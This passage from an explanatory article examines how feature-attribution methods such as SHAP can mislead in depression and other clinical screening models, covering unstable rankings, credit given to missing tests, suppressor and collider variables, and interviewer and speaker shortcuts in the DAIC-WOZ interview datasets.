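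The simplest test is to remove the features with the highest attributions and see how far the output moves. If replacing the woman's voice with an average one left her estimate unchanged at 0.59, something would be wrong with an attribution of 0.25 to her voice. But the tester has to substitute some value for the removed feature, and if the attribution method chose its substitute in the same way, the test and the attribution can share the same error.

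Retraining avoids feeding unfamiliar inputs to the model. Researchers delete the top features from all the training data, train a new model and measure the loss of accuracy. However, the new model can find the same information in the remaining features. In the three-modality depression tool, facial features ranked near the top of the SHAP summary, yet leaving them out lowered accuracy by only 0.004. This could mean either that the full model relied on the face and the smaller one found a substitute in the words, or that the attributions were misleading.

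A third check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, or trains it on shuffled labels. If an explanation looks the same afterwards, it cannot be describing what the model learned. Kamalov cites work showing that some methods produce plausible maps insensitive to the model or the data. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the model and still describe it badly. Attributions can also be deliberately manipulated, and Sarpong and Commey report attacks that produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

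### When attributions match medical knowledge

Developers often skip these tests and instead check whether the attributions agree with the medical literature. Vos, Ebrahimpour and van Eijk did this in a 2026 study of schizophrenia. They trained XGBoost models on three open collections of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. One collection covered acute stress, and the other two covered schizophrenia at rest and during tasks, with healthy people for comparison. Stress during a recording affected both the brainwaves and the models' accuracy, so the researchers developed a way to remove its traces. The adjusted models generalised better.

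They also used explanation methods to compare the models' patterns with the brain regions and frequencies that earlier studies had linked to schizophrenia. James Cook University's *Scientists develop 'explainable' AI tools to help doctors diagnose mental illness* said the adjusted models' patterns "aligned with established medical knowledge". Xinhua's *Researchers in Australia develop explainable AI for mental illness diagnosis* (2026) repeated the claim to an international audience.

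Such a match is evidence only to the extent that a model relying on the wrong signal would not have produced it. If the patients found the laboratory more stressful than the healthy volunteers did, an unadjusted model could separate the two groups by their stress, and its attributions might still fall on regions and frequencies that appear in the schizophrenia literature. The study's adjustment reduces this risk, but antipsychotic drugs also alter the EEG, and healthy volunteers do not usually take them.

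A longer list of known markers also makes chance matches more likely. If published studies had implicated half of all combinations of region and frequency, the two highest-ranked features would both be on the list by chance one time in four. A researcher who looks at the attributions before searching for supporting papers will find a match even more often.

The comparison is still useful because a mismatch can expose a fault. If the highest attributions had fallen on electrodes that mostly pick up eye movements, the researchers would have had good reason to distrust the model. A match would be more convincing if they had listed the expected markers before training and shown that models trained on shuffled diagnoses matched them less often. Even then, the test would count against a model that relied on a real but previously unknown marker.

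### Do the rankings survive retraining?

An attribution can be faithful to one trained model and still be a poor guide to the illness, because another equally accurate model may use different features. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *RoSHAP* with a well-known dataset of 72 leukaemia patients, each with 7,129 measurements of gene activity. They divided the patients into training and test groups in three different ways and trained a model each time. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but the three genes with the highest SHAP values differed from one model to the next. A laboratory using these values to plan expensive follow-up experiments would have chosen different genes depending on how the patients were divided.

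Nobody knows for certain which genes should rank highest, so Xiang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew the answer. The data had 600 cases and 1,000 features, only 10 of which were related to the outcome. A single SHAP run ranked four of those 10 features in its top 10. It gave four others a score of zero, including the one they had made the strongest.

Their remedy is to repeatedly draw a new sample from the original cases, allowing repeats, then retrain the model and recalculate the attributions. After many rounds, each feature receives the score (1 − P₀) × m²/s, where P₀ is the share of rounds in which its attribution was zero, m is the median of its non-zero attributions and s is the standard deviation of all its attributions, including zeros. Features that contribute often, strongly and consistently therefore score high. With 1,000 rounds, the strongest feature ranked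 first and eight of the ten ranked in the top 12. Ten rounds worked nearly as well for the strong features, but one weak feature dropped to 317th place.

The same problem affects explanations of single cases. Xiang and colleagues retrained an image classifier 50 times and examined its explanations for a photograph of a ship, which most of the versions recognised. The highest attribution fell on the water in one version and on the hull in another. A patient's screening report comes from one trained model, so a routine software update could change the reasons given for her risk estimate without changing the estimate.

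Although leukaemia genes and ships have little to do with depression, depression datasets have the conditions that make rankings unstable. The simulation had fewer than two features per case, whereas the three-modality tool had almost four inputs per participant, many of them correlated. Repetition does not solve every problem, because if every recording of a depressed patient came from the same noisy room, the noise would rank highly in every round.

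In *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report a change in ranking in a depression-detection model and interpret it psychologically. Their model represents an interview as a graph, with a node for each utterance and links between neighbouring utterances. It marks each utterance for eight kinds of psychological expression, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and positive coping. They then added a persona, one of four profiles that describe a person's background, typical symptoms and way of talking.

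Positive coping ranked above hopelessness in the SHAP analysis without the persona, but adding the persona moved hopelessness up and coping down. Vyalla and colleagues conclude that the persona makes the model more sensitive to signs of distress. The persona also raised the average F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 87.3 to 90.0 on one set of interviews and from 69.4 to 71.4 on another.

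Their conclusion may be right, but two more mundane explanations are possible. First, the personas include information about symptoms, so they overlap with the eight existing categories, and Shapley values redistribute credit when a new input overlaps with old ones. Second, the ranking might also have changed if the researchers had simply retrained the same model. The first set had only 107 real interviews for training and 35 for evaluation, and the researchers added 992 interviews written by a language model to the training data. They averaged five models with different random starts to stabilize the predictions, but they don't report how much the SHAP ranking varies between runs, so a reader cannot tell whether the swap is larger than ordinary variation.

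### Credit for tests that nobody did

Clinics often have incomplete data. A patient may refuse to be on camera, or a wearable may run out of power. The program then fills the gap with a substitute, which can receive an attribution. Suppose the woman had switched off her camera, and the program had used an average face instead. If it reported +0.18 for her voice and −0.02 for her face, one tenth of the total attribution, ignoring signs, would belong to a face that was never recorded. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution.

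To measure it, Kamalov used records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Everyone had complete data on six modalities. Kamalov hid four of these (MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test) in every combination, from one at a time to all four together, which gives 15 patterns of missing data. The model predicted who would develop dementia using each of five common ways of handling the gaps. With only six modalities, Kamalov could calculate the Shapley values exactly, so errors in estimating them cannot explain the results.

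On average, 12–23% of the attribution went to modalities that the model had not received. The share rose from 5–10% with one modality hidden to 28–45% with all four hidden. Amyloid PET, the modality most often missing in the full set of records, received the most. The best strategy filled each gap with an average value and flagged it as missing, but 12% of the attribution still went to missing modalities. The problem was hard to detect from accuracy, because the area under the curve was 0.88–0.90 with data hidden and about 0.91 with complete data.

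The choice of baseline could hide phantom attribution. When Kamalov filled the gaps with average values and also used average values as the baseline, phantom attribution was exactly zero, because the filled-in values were identical to the baseline. When the baseline was a sample of real participants, the same strategy had a phantom share of 17.8%.

Some of this credit may be valid. Doctors do not order tests at random, so the absence of a test can be informative about a patient, and Kamalov accepts that the measure cannot separate this information from credit for invented values. But a clinician who reads "PET scan: −0.05" will naturally assume that the patient had a PET scan. A tool that combines voice, face and text also has to handle missing data, but nobody has shown how large the effect is in depression screening.

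### Turning attributions into prose

Some developers pass the attribution table to a language model, which writes a short report for the clinician. A separate program makes the prediction, so the language model is not asked to judge the patient and give its own reasons. Kamalov tested this practice on 40 of the participants. Three open models from the Qwen2.5 family and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 51,200 reports under four sets of instructions. Kamalov could restore the hidden test results to check any statement about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a change as real if the predicted probability shifted by at least 0.10.

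| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged: open models | Missing tests acknowledged: Claude | Correct about the effect of a missing test: open models | Correct about the effect of a missing test: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution table and list of available tests | 47.9% | 90.0% | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| The same, with missing tests named | 88.1% | 88.2% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fixed template | 84.8% | 94.5% | 40.5% | 81.5% |
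| Template, with claims checked and returned for correction | 83.6% | 95.2% | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests made the open models much more likely to mention them and cut the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. It did not help the models say which test would be worth doing, because an attribution table does not show how a new result would change the prediction. The open models exaggerated the value of further tests, while Claude usually wrote that they would make no difference. Claude's advice became almost always correct only when each statement was checked against the prediction model. Even with this check, the open models were wrong in three cases out of ten.

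The open models also made mistakes about the tests that patients did have. Whatever instructions they were given, about 12–14% of their statements about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk contradicted the attribution table, compared with 0.1% or less for Claude. A physician confirmed errors of direction or fact in 27 of 50 reports by the open models, and Kamalov's automatic checker had caught none of them. The physician only reviewed annotations drafted by another language model, so the count is less reliable than one from two independent readers. In 3% of their reports on patients with complete data, the open models also described an available test as missing.

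Errors in the attributions carried over into the reports. Kamalov writes that each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds that a claim would cite a missing test as evidence. A unit is the whole range from 0% to 100%, so a rise of ten percentage points would increase the odds by only about 7%. Each additional missing test had a far larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.4.

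## Does a high attribution mean the feature is linked to the illness?

Even when an attribution is exact, stable and correctly put into words, its reader can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a report gives a patient's short sleep an attribution of +0.15. A doctor could take this to mean any of three things:

| Claim | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the feature | The program's estimate depends on hours of sleep | Change the number and run the program again |
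| The feature is associated with the disorder | Depression is more common among people who sleep little | Compare people with and without the disorder |
| Changing the feature, or what it reflects, would change the disorder | Sleeping longer would relieve the depression | Help some patients to sleep longer and compare their depression with that of other patients |

None of these claims implies the next. A model can use a feature that has no association with the disorder, and a feature can be associated with a disorder without influencing it. Coughing is associated with pneumonia, for instance, but suppressing the cough does not cure the infection. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have confused these claims, for example by ranking features according to their importance "for the underlying phenomenon". They write that no standard attribution method supports such a ranking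 without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

### An attribution for the microphone

In an invented example, a screening program receives two features: the loudness of a recording in decibels, and the microphone's gain, which is how much it amplifies the sound. Depression makes people speak 6 decibels more quietly. Half the microphones have a gain of 0 and half have a gain of 6, and which one a person gets has nothing to do with depression. One person in five is depressed. With depression counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent,

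loudness = 60 − 6 × depression + gain

In 100 typical recordings, this gives:

| Gain | Depressed? | Loudness | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | Yes | 54 | 10 |
| 6 | No | 66 | 40 |
| 6 | Yes | 60 | 10 |

One man's recording has a loudness of 60 and a gain of 6. Of the 50 recordings with a loudness of 60, 10 come from depressed people, as do 10 of the 50 with a gain of 6. Either value alone therefore leaves his risk at the average of 0.2. But everyone with both values is depressed, so together they raise his risk to 1. Whichever feature the Shapley calculation adds first contributes nothing, and the other contributes 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, each feature receives 0.4.

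The program uses the gain. Without it, the program could not distinguish a quiet speaker with a sensitive microphone from an ordinary speaker with a less sensitive one. But gain is a suppressor, meaning that it has no association with depression and improves the prediction only by correcting the loudness. Loudness is associated with depression, since everyone with a loudness of 54 is depressed and nobody with a loudness of 66 is. However, the man's quiet speech is an effect of his depression, so speaking louder would not help him recover.

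Looking at many patients would not expose the mistake. The gain's attribution is +0.4 for depressed people with sensitive microphones, −0.1 for people without depression who have less sensitive ones, and zero for everyone else. A researcher who plotted these values would see positive attributions only at high gain and negative ones only at low gain. They would naturally conclude that sensitive microphones go with depression, although exactly 20% of the people in each microphone group are depressed.

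These figures were calculated by filling in absent features with values from people who match the patient on the remaining features. Using values from people chosen at random gives the microphone an even higher attribution. Suppose the program calculates the risk as (60 + gain − loudness)/6, which is correct for every recording in the table. The average gain is 3 and the average loudness is 61.8, so the man's gain gets an attribution of (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5 and his loudness gets (61.8 − 60)/6 = 0.3.

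Anyone can work out that formula by hand, so replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one, as Rudin recommends, would not prevent this misreading. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make this point about simple models in general in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). A linear model may give a feature weight because it carries information about the target or because it cancels noise in another feature, and the weights alone don't show which.

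### Colliders

Loudness in this example is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here depression and gain (depression → loudness ← gain). The two causes are unrelated in the whole population but become related among people recorded at the same loudness. Of the 50 people recorded at 60 decibels, all those with a gain of 6 are depressed and none of those with a gain of 0 are. Statisticians call such an association collider bias.

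*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines a confounder as a variable that influences both a feature and the target. If poverty led both to noisy housing and to depression, background noise in a recording would predict depression without causing it, whereas a pure suppressor predicts nothing on its own.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate collider bias with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified model,

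glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 or 0 and has a prevalence of 15%. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 units, with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. After an average breakfast, a glucose reading of 129 is exactly halfway between the values expected without diabetes (109) and with it (149), so the risk stays at 15%. After a breakfast with 110 units of carbohydrate, the model predicts a reading of 129 for a healthy person, so the risk falls far below 1%. After only 10 units, the carbohydrate is too little to explain the reading, and the risk rises above 99%.

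A large breakfast therefore lowers the estimated risk at any given glucose level, so high carbohydrate intake gets negative Shapley values. Someone who read those values as facts about the illness would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, when it is only another possible explanation for the high glucose reading.

Collider bias can also reverse the sign of the attribution for a feature that is associated with the illness. In a second simulation, Martin and Haufe predict type 2 diabetes from body mass index (BMI), current blood glucose and average blood sugar. BMI alone has the expected positive relationship with diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative for people with a high BMI. This happens because BMI also affects both sugar measurements, so a high BMI accounts for part of a high reading and leaves less of it to be explained by diabetes. A depression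 model could likewise give a real risk factor a negative attribution if its inputs also included several of that factor's effects.

### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe propose a remedy called causal context Shapley, or cc-Shapley. It keeps the weights of the ordinary Shapley formula but changes how the other features enter the calculation:

φ_cc(X_j) = Σ_S w(S) × ( E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

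Here w(S) is the ordinary Shapley weight for the set S, Y is the illness, and X_j is the feature of interest. E[Y | …] is the average of Y given the information after the bar. If Y is 1 for people who have the illness and 0 for those who don't, this average is the risk of illness. do(S) means that someone sets the features in S instead of observing them, so their usual causes no longer affect them.

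For the microphone, do(loudness = 60) would mean that an engineer resets every recording to 60 decibels. Loudness then no longer depends on depression or gain, so knowing the gain leaves the risk at 0.2. Knowing the gain alone doesn't change the risk either, so its cc-Shapley value is zero. Loudness keeps its attribution because the risk rises from 0.2 to 1 if the engineer sets the gain to 6 and then observes a loudness of 60. Averaging this increase of 0.8 with the zero that loudness contributes on its own gives 0.4.

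That result fits the causal story, but the two values add up to only 0.4, while the man's risk rose by 0.8. Developers chose Shapley values partly because the attributions account for the whole output, and the remedy gives up that property.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to know the causal diagram. Martin and Haufe assume that it contains every common cause of its variables and that the random influences on different variables are independent, which they call an oversimplification. Given a diagram, their procedure estimates how each variable depends on its causes and simulates data in which the context features are set from outside. It then fits two prediction models to the simulated data, one with the feature of interest and one without. It repeats this for every feature and every set of other features, so the amount of computation grows too fast for a tool with hundreds of inputs.

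Software can sometimes work out the causal diagram. Martin and Haufe tested 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, using an algorithm that recovers the causal direction when the noise does not follow a bell curve. When a second feature acted mainly as a collider, ordinary conditioning changed the first feature's apparent importance, while the causal version left it almost unchanged. They also used real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations were known. Two of the proteins had mixed or negative Shapley values, although each on its own had a positive relationship with the target protein. The causal version largely corrected this mismatch.

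Depression researchers have no comparable diagram linking sleep, speech, movement and mood, and some of the links probably run both ways. The method also requires features with a fixed meaning, such as hours of sleep, so pixels in a face video would not qualify.

### Which methods give suppressors credit?

Martin and Haufe focus on Shapley values, but the problem extends well beyond them. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what common methods do in a problem with two features. One feature contains the signal plus noise. The other contains only noise, which is correlated with the noise in the first. The best possible model subtracts some of the second feature from the first. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the ratio of the second weight to the first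 is −c × s₁/s₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and a noise standard deviation three times as large in the first feature, the noise-only feature has 2.4 times the weight of the informative one in magnitude.

| Method | What it measures | Credit for the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with random or matched filling | Average change in output over all orders of adding features | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on a path from the baseline to the patient | Yes |
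| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted around the patient | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values between people | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output after setting everyone's feature to the same value | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change in the features that reverses the output | Yes |
| Marginal plot | Average output among people who really have a given value | No |
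| FIRM | How much the averages in a marginal plot vary | No |
| Pattern | Covariance between a feature and the model's output | No |

Whether Shapley values give the suppressor false credit depends on what they divide up. If they divide a measure of the model's overall fit instead of its output for one person, the suppressor receives zero, but only when the calculation uses a single trained model. Retraining a model for each set of features brings the false credit back.

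The usual tests of faithfulness do not detect the problem, because they too depend on what happens when a feature is missing. Without the gain, the microphone program could no longer identify the depressed people recorded at 60 decibels, who are half of all the depressed people in the example. The test would therefore correctly show that gain is important to the program's accuracy, but this does not make gain a sign of depression.

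A proof about two features does not show how large the effect is with many features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations with 64 features. The simulations used 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes was in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left, even though the upper right contained no information about the class.

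The researchers trained simple linear classifiers and checked whether each method ranked the informative pixels above the others. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance reached an area under the curve of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP did moderately well but highlighted the upper right corner. Pattern and FIRM scored almost perfectly. Because the researchers built the data themselves, they knew which pixels were informative, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for a real depression dataset. They also made the data linear, with a strong suppressor, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often SHAP is misleading in practice.

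Image explanations are also biased towards visually striking features. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which attribution methods favoured such features whether they were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. A tool that analyses face video could make the same error, for instance by favouring glasses or a bright window.

Suppressors are probably common in medicine. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Sex could similarly be a suppressor in a speech tool, because men and women differ in average pitch. But depression is also more common in women, so sex would be partly a suppressor and partly a correlate of the illness. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined the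 correct importance for such mixed cases.

### Testing one feature at a time

A researcher can test whether a feature is associated with depression without using the model, by comparing that feature in people with and without the disorder. This comparison avoids collider bias because it holds no other feature fixed. Pattern similarly relates each feature separately to the model's output, and Haufe and colleagues describe newer versions for nonlinear models and single cases.

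Testing features one at a time misses information that exists only in combinations. Suppose that people develop an illness when they carry exactly one of two gene variants, and that half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Half of the people with the first variant would be ill, as would half of those without it, and the same would be true of the second. Separate comparisons would show no link to the illness, although the two variants together determine who is ill. Martin and Haufe use a similar argument to reject one-at-a-time importance as a complete solution.

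It also fails to explain the man's result. His gain correctly receives zero, but so does his loudness, because a loudness of 60 on its own leaves the risk at 0.2. The rise from 0.2 to 1 remains unexplained. A separate comparison is still a sensible minimum check before calling a highly ranked feature a sign of depression. A feature that fails the check may be a suppressor, part of an interaction, or noise.

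### Are attributions at least true of the model?

A defender of SHAP can answer that critics expect too much of it, because SHAP explains a model, and the model did use the microphone's gain. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls random filling "true to the model" and matched filling "true to the data". The first suits someone checking how a lender's program scored an application, and the second suits a biologist looking for patterns in nature. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) adds that explaining a model is the easier task, because researchers can run the model as often as they like but usually need new data to establish facts about the outcome.

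This is a good defence of attributions as a tool for checking software, but it is less useful to someone who wants objective evidence about a patient. Attributions that are "true to the data" can still give weight to suppressors, as when matched filling gave the microphone an attribution of 0.4.

A model may use a feature to correct for that feature's influence. An auditor who saw a large attribution for microphone gain might tell the developer to remove it so that the equipment could not affect anyone's result, but removing it would cause the equipment to affect results. With the gain included, the program's average estimate is 0.2 for both kinds of microphone. Using loudness alone, it would average 0.36 for people with the less sensitive microphones and 0.04 for the others, although depression is equally common in both groups. Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that a model may give weight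 to a protected characteristic, such as sex, to remove its influence.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) challenge the defence more directly by asking whether an attribution can reveal how a model would respond if one feature changed a little. Their theorems cover any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up as Shapley values do. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

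Suppose a program uses only pause length, and it gives a woman an estimate of 0.6 when its average estimate is 0.2. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, +0.4, to her pause length. But slightly longer pauses might raise her estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the shape of the curve relating pause length to the estimate near her value. The attribution is the same in all three cases because it compares her with the baseline, which may be far from her value.

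Bilodeau and colleagues prove that adding features does not help if the type of model is flexible enough. For any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both. They treat the user as someone running a test to tell two behaviours apart, such as a rising and a falling output, with nothing but the attribution to go on. They then prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

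For example, a test that detects 80% of falling outputs would correctly recognise at most 20% of rising ones. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "falling" 80% of the time would do equally well.

Sensitivity and specificity here describe the worst case among all the models in the class, so attributions might still work well for the models that developers train. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guesswork in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

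None of the eight datasets concerned mental health, and many screening tools use decision trees instead of neural networks. However, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down which models could have produced it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead.

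*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how SHAP values could mislead a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The doctor sees a plot in which the SHAP values for age rise with age among patients similar to their own, and infers that the model would give their patient a higher risk if the patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk falls with age, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

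One proposed remedy is a card that accompanies the explanation. It takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age in the model and shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the range is narrow, the doctor can read the SHAP plot as showing how the prediction responds to age. If it is wide, the card carries a warning against reading the plot that way. In a model that only adds up separate effects, this reading is always right.

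Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend testing the model directly. To learn whether longer pauses would raise an estimate, a developer can change the pause length and run the model again. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs on a model with ten features would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Such a test would show how the model behaves, but not how the patient's depression would respond to the same change.

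### Changing the output without changing the patient

Some tools report a counterfactual explanation instead of a list of attributions, describing a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the result. This sounds like advice, so readers may take it as a claim about what causes the illness.

*Detecting and explaining postpartum depression in real-time with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a tool whose classifier was trained on 1,491 survey responses and was 91% accurate. The classifier gave one woman an 84% probability of postpartum depression. In the explanation, the result was reversed by changing her age band from 30–35 to 35–40 and her answer about problems bonding with her baby from "sometimes" to "no". She cannot change her age, and answering "no" would not improve her relationship with her baby. The explanation may still be useful as an account of what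 the classifier responds to.

This mistake is harder to notice with wearable data. *RealAC* (2025) describes a hypothetical device that predicts an anxiety episode and tells the wearer that the risk would have been lower with under 30 minutes of screen time in the past two hours. The paper presents such explanations as a basis for action. But the person may have been scrolling because they were already anxious, in which case putting the phone away could lower the predicted risk without reducing the anxiety. The *RealAC* method avoids impossible suggestions, such as taking more steps without covering more distance, but this does not show that following its suggestions would have made the person feel better.

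The microphone example has both kinds of gap. If the man spoke 6 decibels louder, the program's estimate would fall from 1 to 0, but he would still be depressed. The estimate would also fall to 0 if the gain input were changed from 6 to 0 and the recorded loudness were held fixed. But actually turning down the microphone would lower the recorded loudness to 54 as well, so the estimate would stay at 1. Changing the gain input lowers the estimate only if the new value is false. A counterfactual that changes one input and holds the rest fixed may therefore be wrong even about the program's estimate from a new recording.

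König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, separate actions that change a prediction from actions that improve the real condition. In their example, a hospital uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor could change the prediction by taking cough drops, which hide a symptom but do nothing about the infection. Vaccination, by contrast, acts on the risk of infection itself. They argue that recommendations should aim at improvement, and define the probability of it as

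γ(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x_before)

where a is the action, x_before is what is known about the person beforehand, and Y_after = 1 means that the real outcome is the desired one. The model's prediction does not appear in the formula. The method looks for the least costly action that makes γ high enough, and considers only actions on causes of the outcome.

König and colleagues' method, like cc-Shapley, requires causal knowledge that the prediction model does not contain. Estimating the effect of a change on one person requires equations for how each variable depends on its causes. A causal diagram is enough to estimate the average effect among similar people, provided there are no hidden common causes. Before using the method to recommend longer sleep to a patient with depression, researchers would have to know how much poor sleep causes low mood and vice versa.

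## What do screening models respond to?

A screening model may respond to signs of poor sleep, which has a known connection with depression. It may also rely on something unrelated to depression, such as the questions an interviewer happened to ask. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unconnected with the illness. Many depression-detection studies use the same few collections of recorded interviews, so a shortcut in one collection can distort a large part of the research.

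### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

The most widely used collection, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), contains interviews with 189 people from the Los Angeles area, some of them US military veterans. The interviewer is Ellie, an animated character. A person in another room controls her and chooses what she says from 191 fixed utterances, which include questions, expressions of sympathy and noises such as "uh huh". Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, and researchers usually count the 56 who reached the standard cut-off as depressed.

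Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) estimate in *DAIC-WOZ* that researchers have cited the DAIC-WOZ interview collection more than 1,000 times. They attribute its popularity to careful data collection and a shortage of alternatives. Recordings of people discussing their mental health are hard to share, and DAIC-WOZ partly solves this by releasing facial measurements instead of video. A later version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews and a fully automatic Ellie.

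The official split of DAIC-WOZ has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 47 for the final test. Competition organisers withheld the test labels, so the published results that Burdisso and colleagues compared came from the 35 development interviews. Only 12 of those participants are depressed, so detecting one more of them raises sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

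### Clues in the interviewer's questions

Burdisso and colleagues noticed that models tended to score higher when given Ellie's words as well as the participant's. To find out why, they trained models on one speaker's words at a time. A transformer reached an average F1 score of 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. A graph network, which links words to the interviews they occur in, reached 0.85 and 0.88. Both models could therefore identify depressed participants at least as well from Ellie's words alone as from the participants' own.

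The graph network also gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group. The researchers treated words with a probability above one half as keywords and plotted where they occurred. The participants' keywords were spread over the whole interview, while Ellie's were concentrated in a stretch after the midpoint, where she asks about past mental health problems. The transformer scored 0.84 again when trained on only the second half of Ellie's words, but 0.60 when trained on only the first half.

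Ellie asks participants whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If someone says yes, she asks how long ago it was and whether they still go to therapy. A model given only these follow-up questions can infer that the person said yes. A past diagnosis is relevant to present risk, but the model gets this information from an interviewer who has already heard the answer. If Ellie asked every participant the same questions, the model would lose this clue.

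Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, extended the experiment to E-DAIC and to ANDROIDS, a collection of interviews with 116 Italian speakers whose diagnoses came from clinicians. The ANDROIDS interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. These are the average F1 scores, from cross-validation for ANDROIDS and from the development interviews for the other two:

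| Collection | Transformer, participant's words | Transformer, interviewer's words | Graph network, participant's words | Graph network, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The results on the held-out test interviews were less consistent. On DAIC-WOZ, the transformer trained on Ellie's words fell to 0.53, while the one trained on the participants' words scored 0.68. On E-DAIC the order was reversed, with 0.56 for the interviewer's words and 0.40 for the participants'. Watawana and colleagues chose the version of each model that scored best on the development interviews, which inflates the development scores.

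An attribution report could reveal this shortcut if it listed individual passages and their speakers. A clinician who saw a high attribution for Ellie's question about therapy would realise that something was wrong. A single total for "text" would hide the problem. The three-modality depression tool described earlier removes the interviewer's turns before analysis, which is more reliable than expecting a reader to notice the shortcut.

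### Recognising the speaker

Because there are so few interviews, researchers often cut each one into short segments and treat every segment as a separate example. All the segments from one person have the same label. If the researchers split the segments at random into training and test data, the same voices end up in both. A model can then score well by recognising a voice and repeating its label.

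In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on DAIC-WOZ. They set aside 38 speakers and tested the models on half of those speakers' segments (714). They trained one version of each model on 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers, and another on 4,403 of those segments plus the remaining 714 from the test speakers. Both versions had the same amount of training data and the same test set, so only the overlap in speakers could explain a difference.

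In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on English speech from E-DAIC and Mandarin speech from MODMA, which has 52 speakers. They used a simple classifier on top of a pretrained speech network.

| Speech and model | Measure | Different speakers in training and test | Same speakers in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, fine-tuned network (Yeh and colleagues) | Accuracy | 58.74% | 97.65% |
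| English, simple classifier (Pattanayak and colleagues) | F1 | 0.481 | 0.747 |
| English, simple classifier (Pattanayak and colleagues) | Area under the curve | 0.643 | 0.888 |
| Mandarin, simple classifier (Pattanayak and colleagues) | F1 | 0.628 | 0.856 |
| Mandarin, simple classifier (Pattanayak and colleagues) | Area under the curve | 0.706 | 0.933 |

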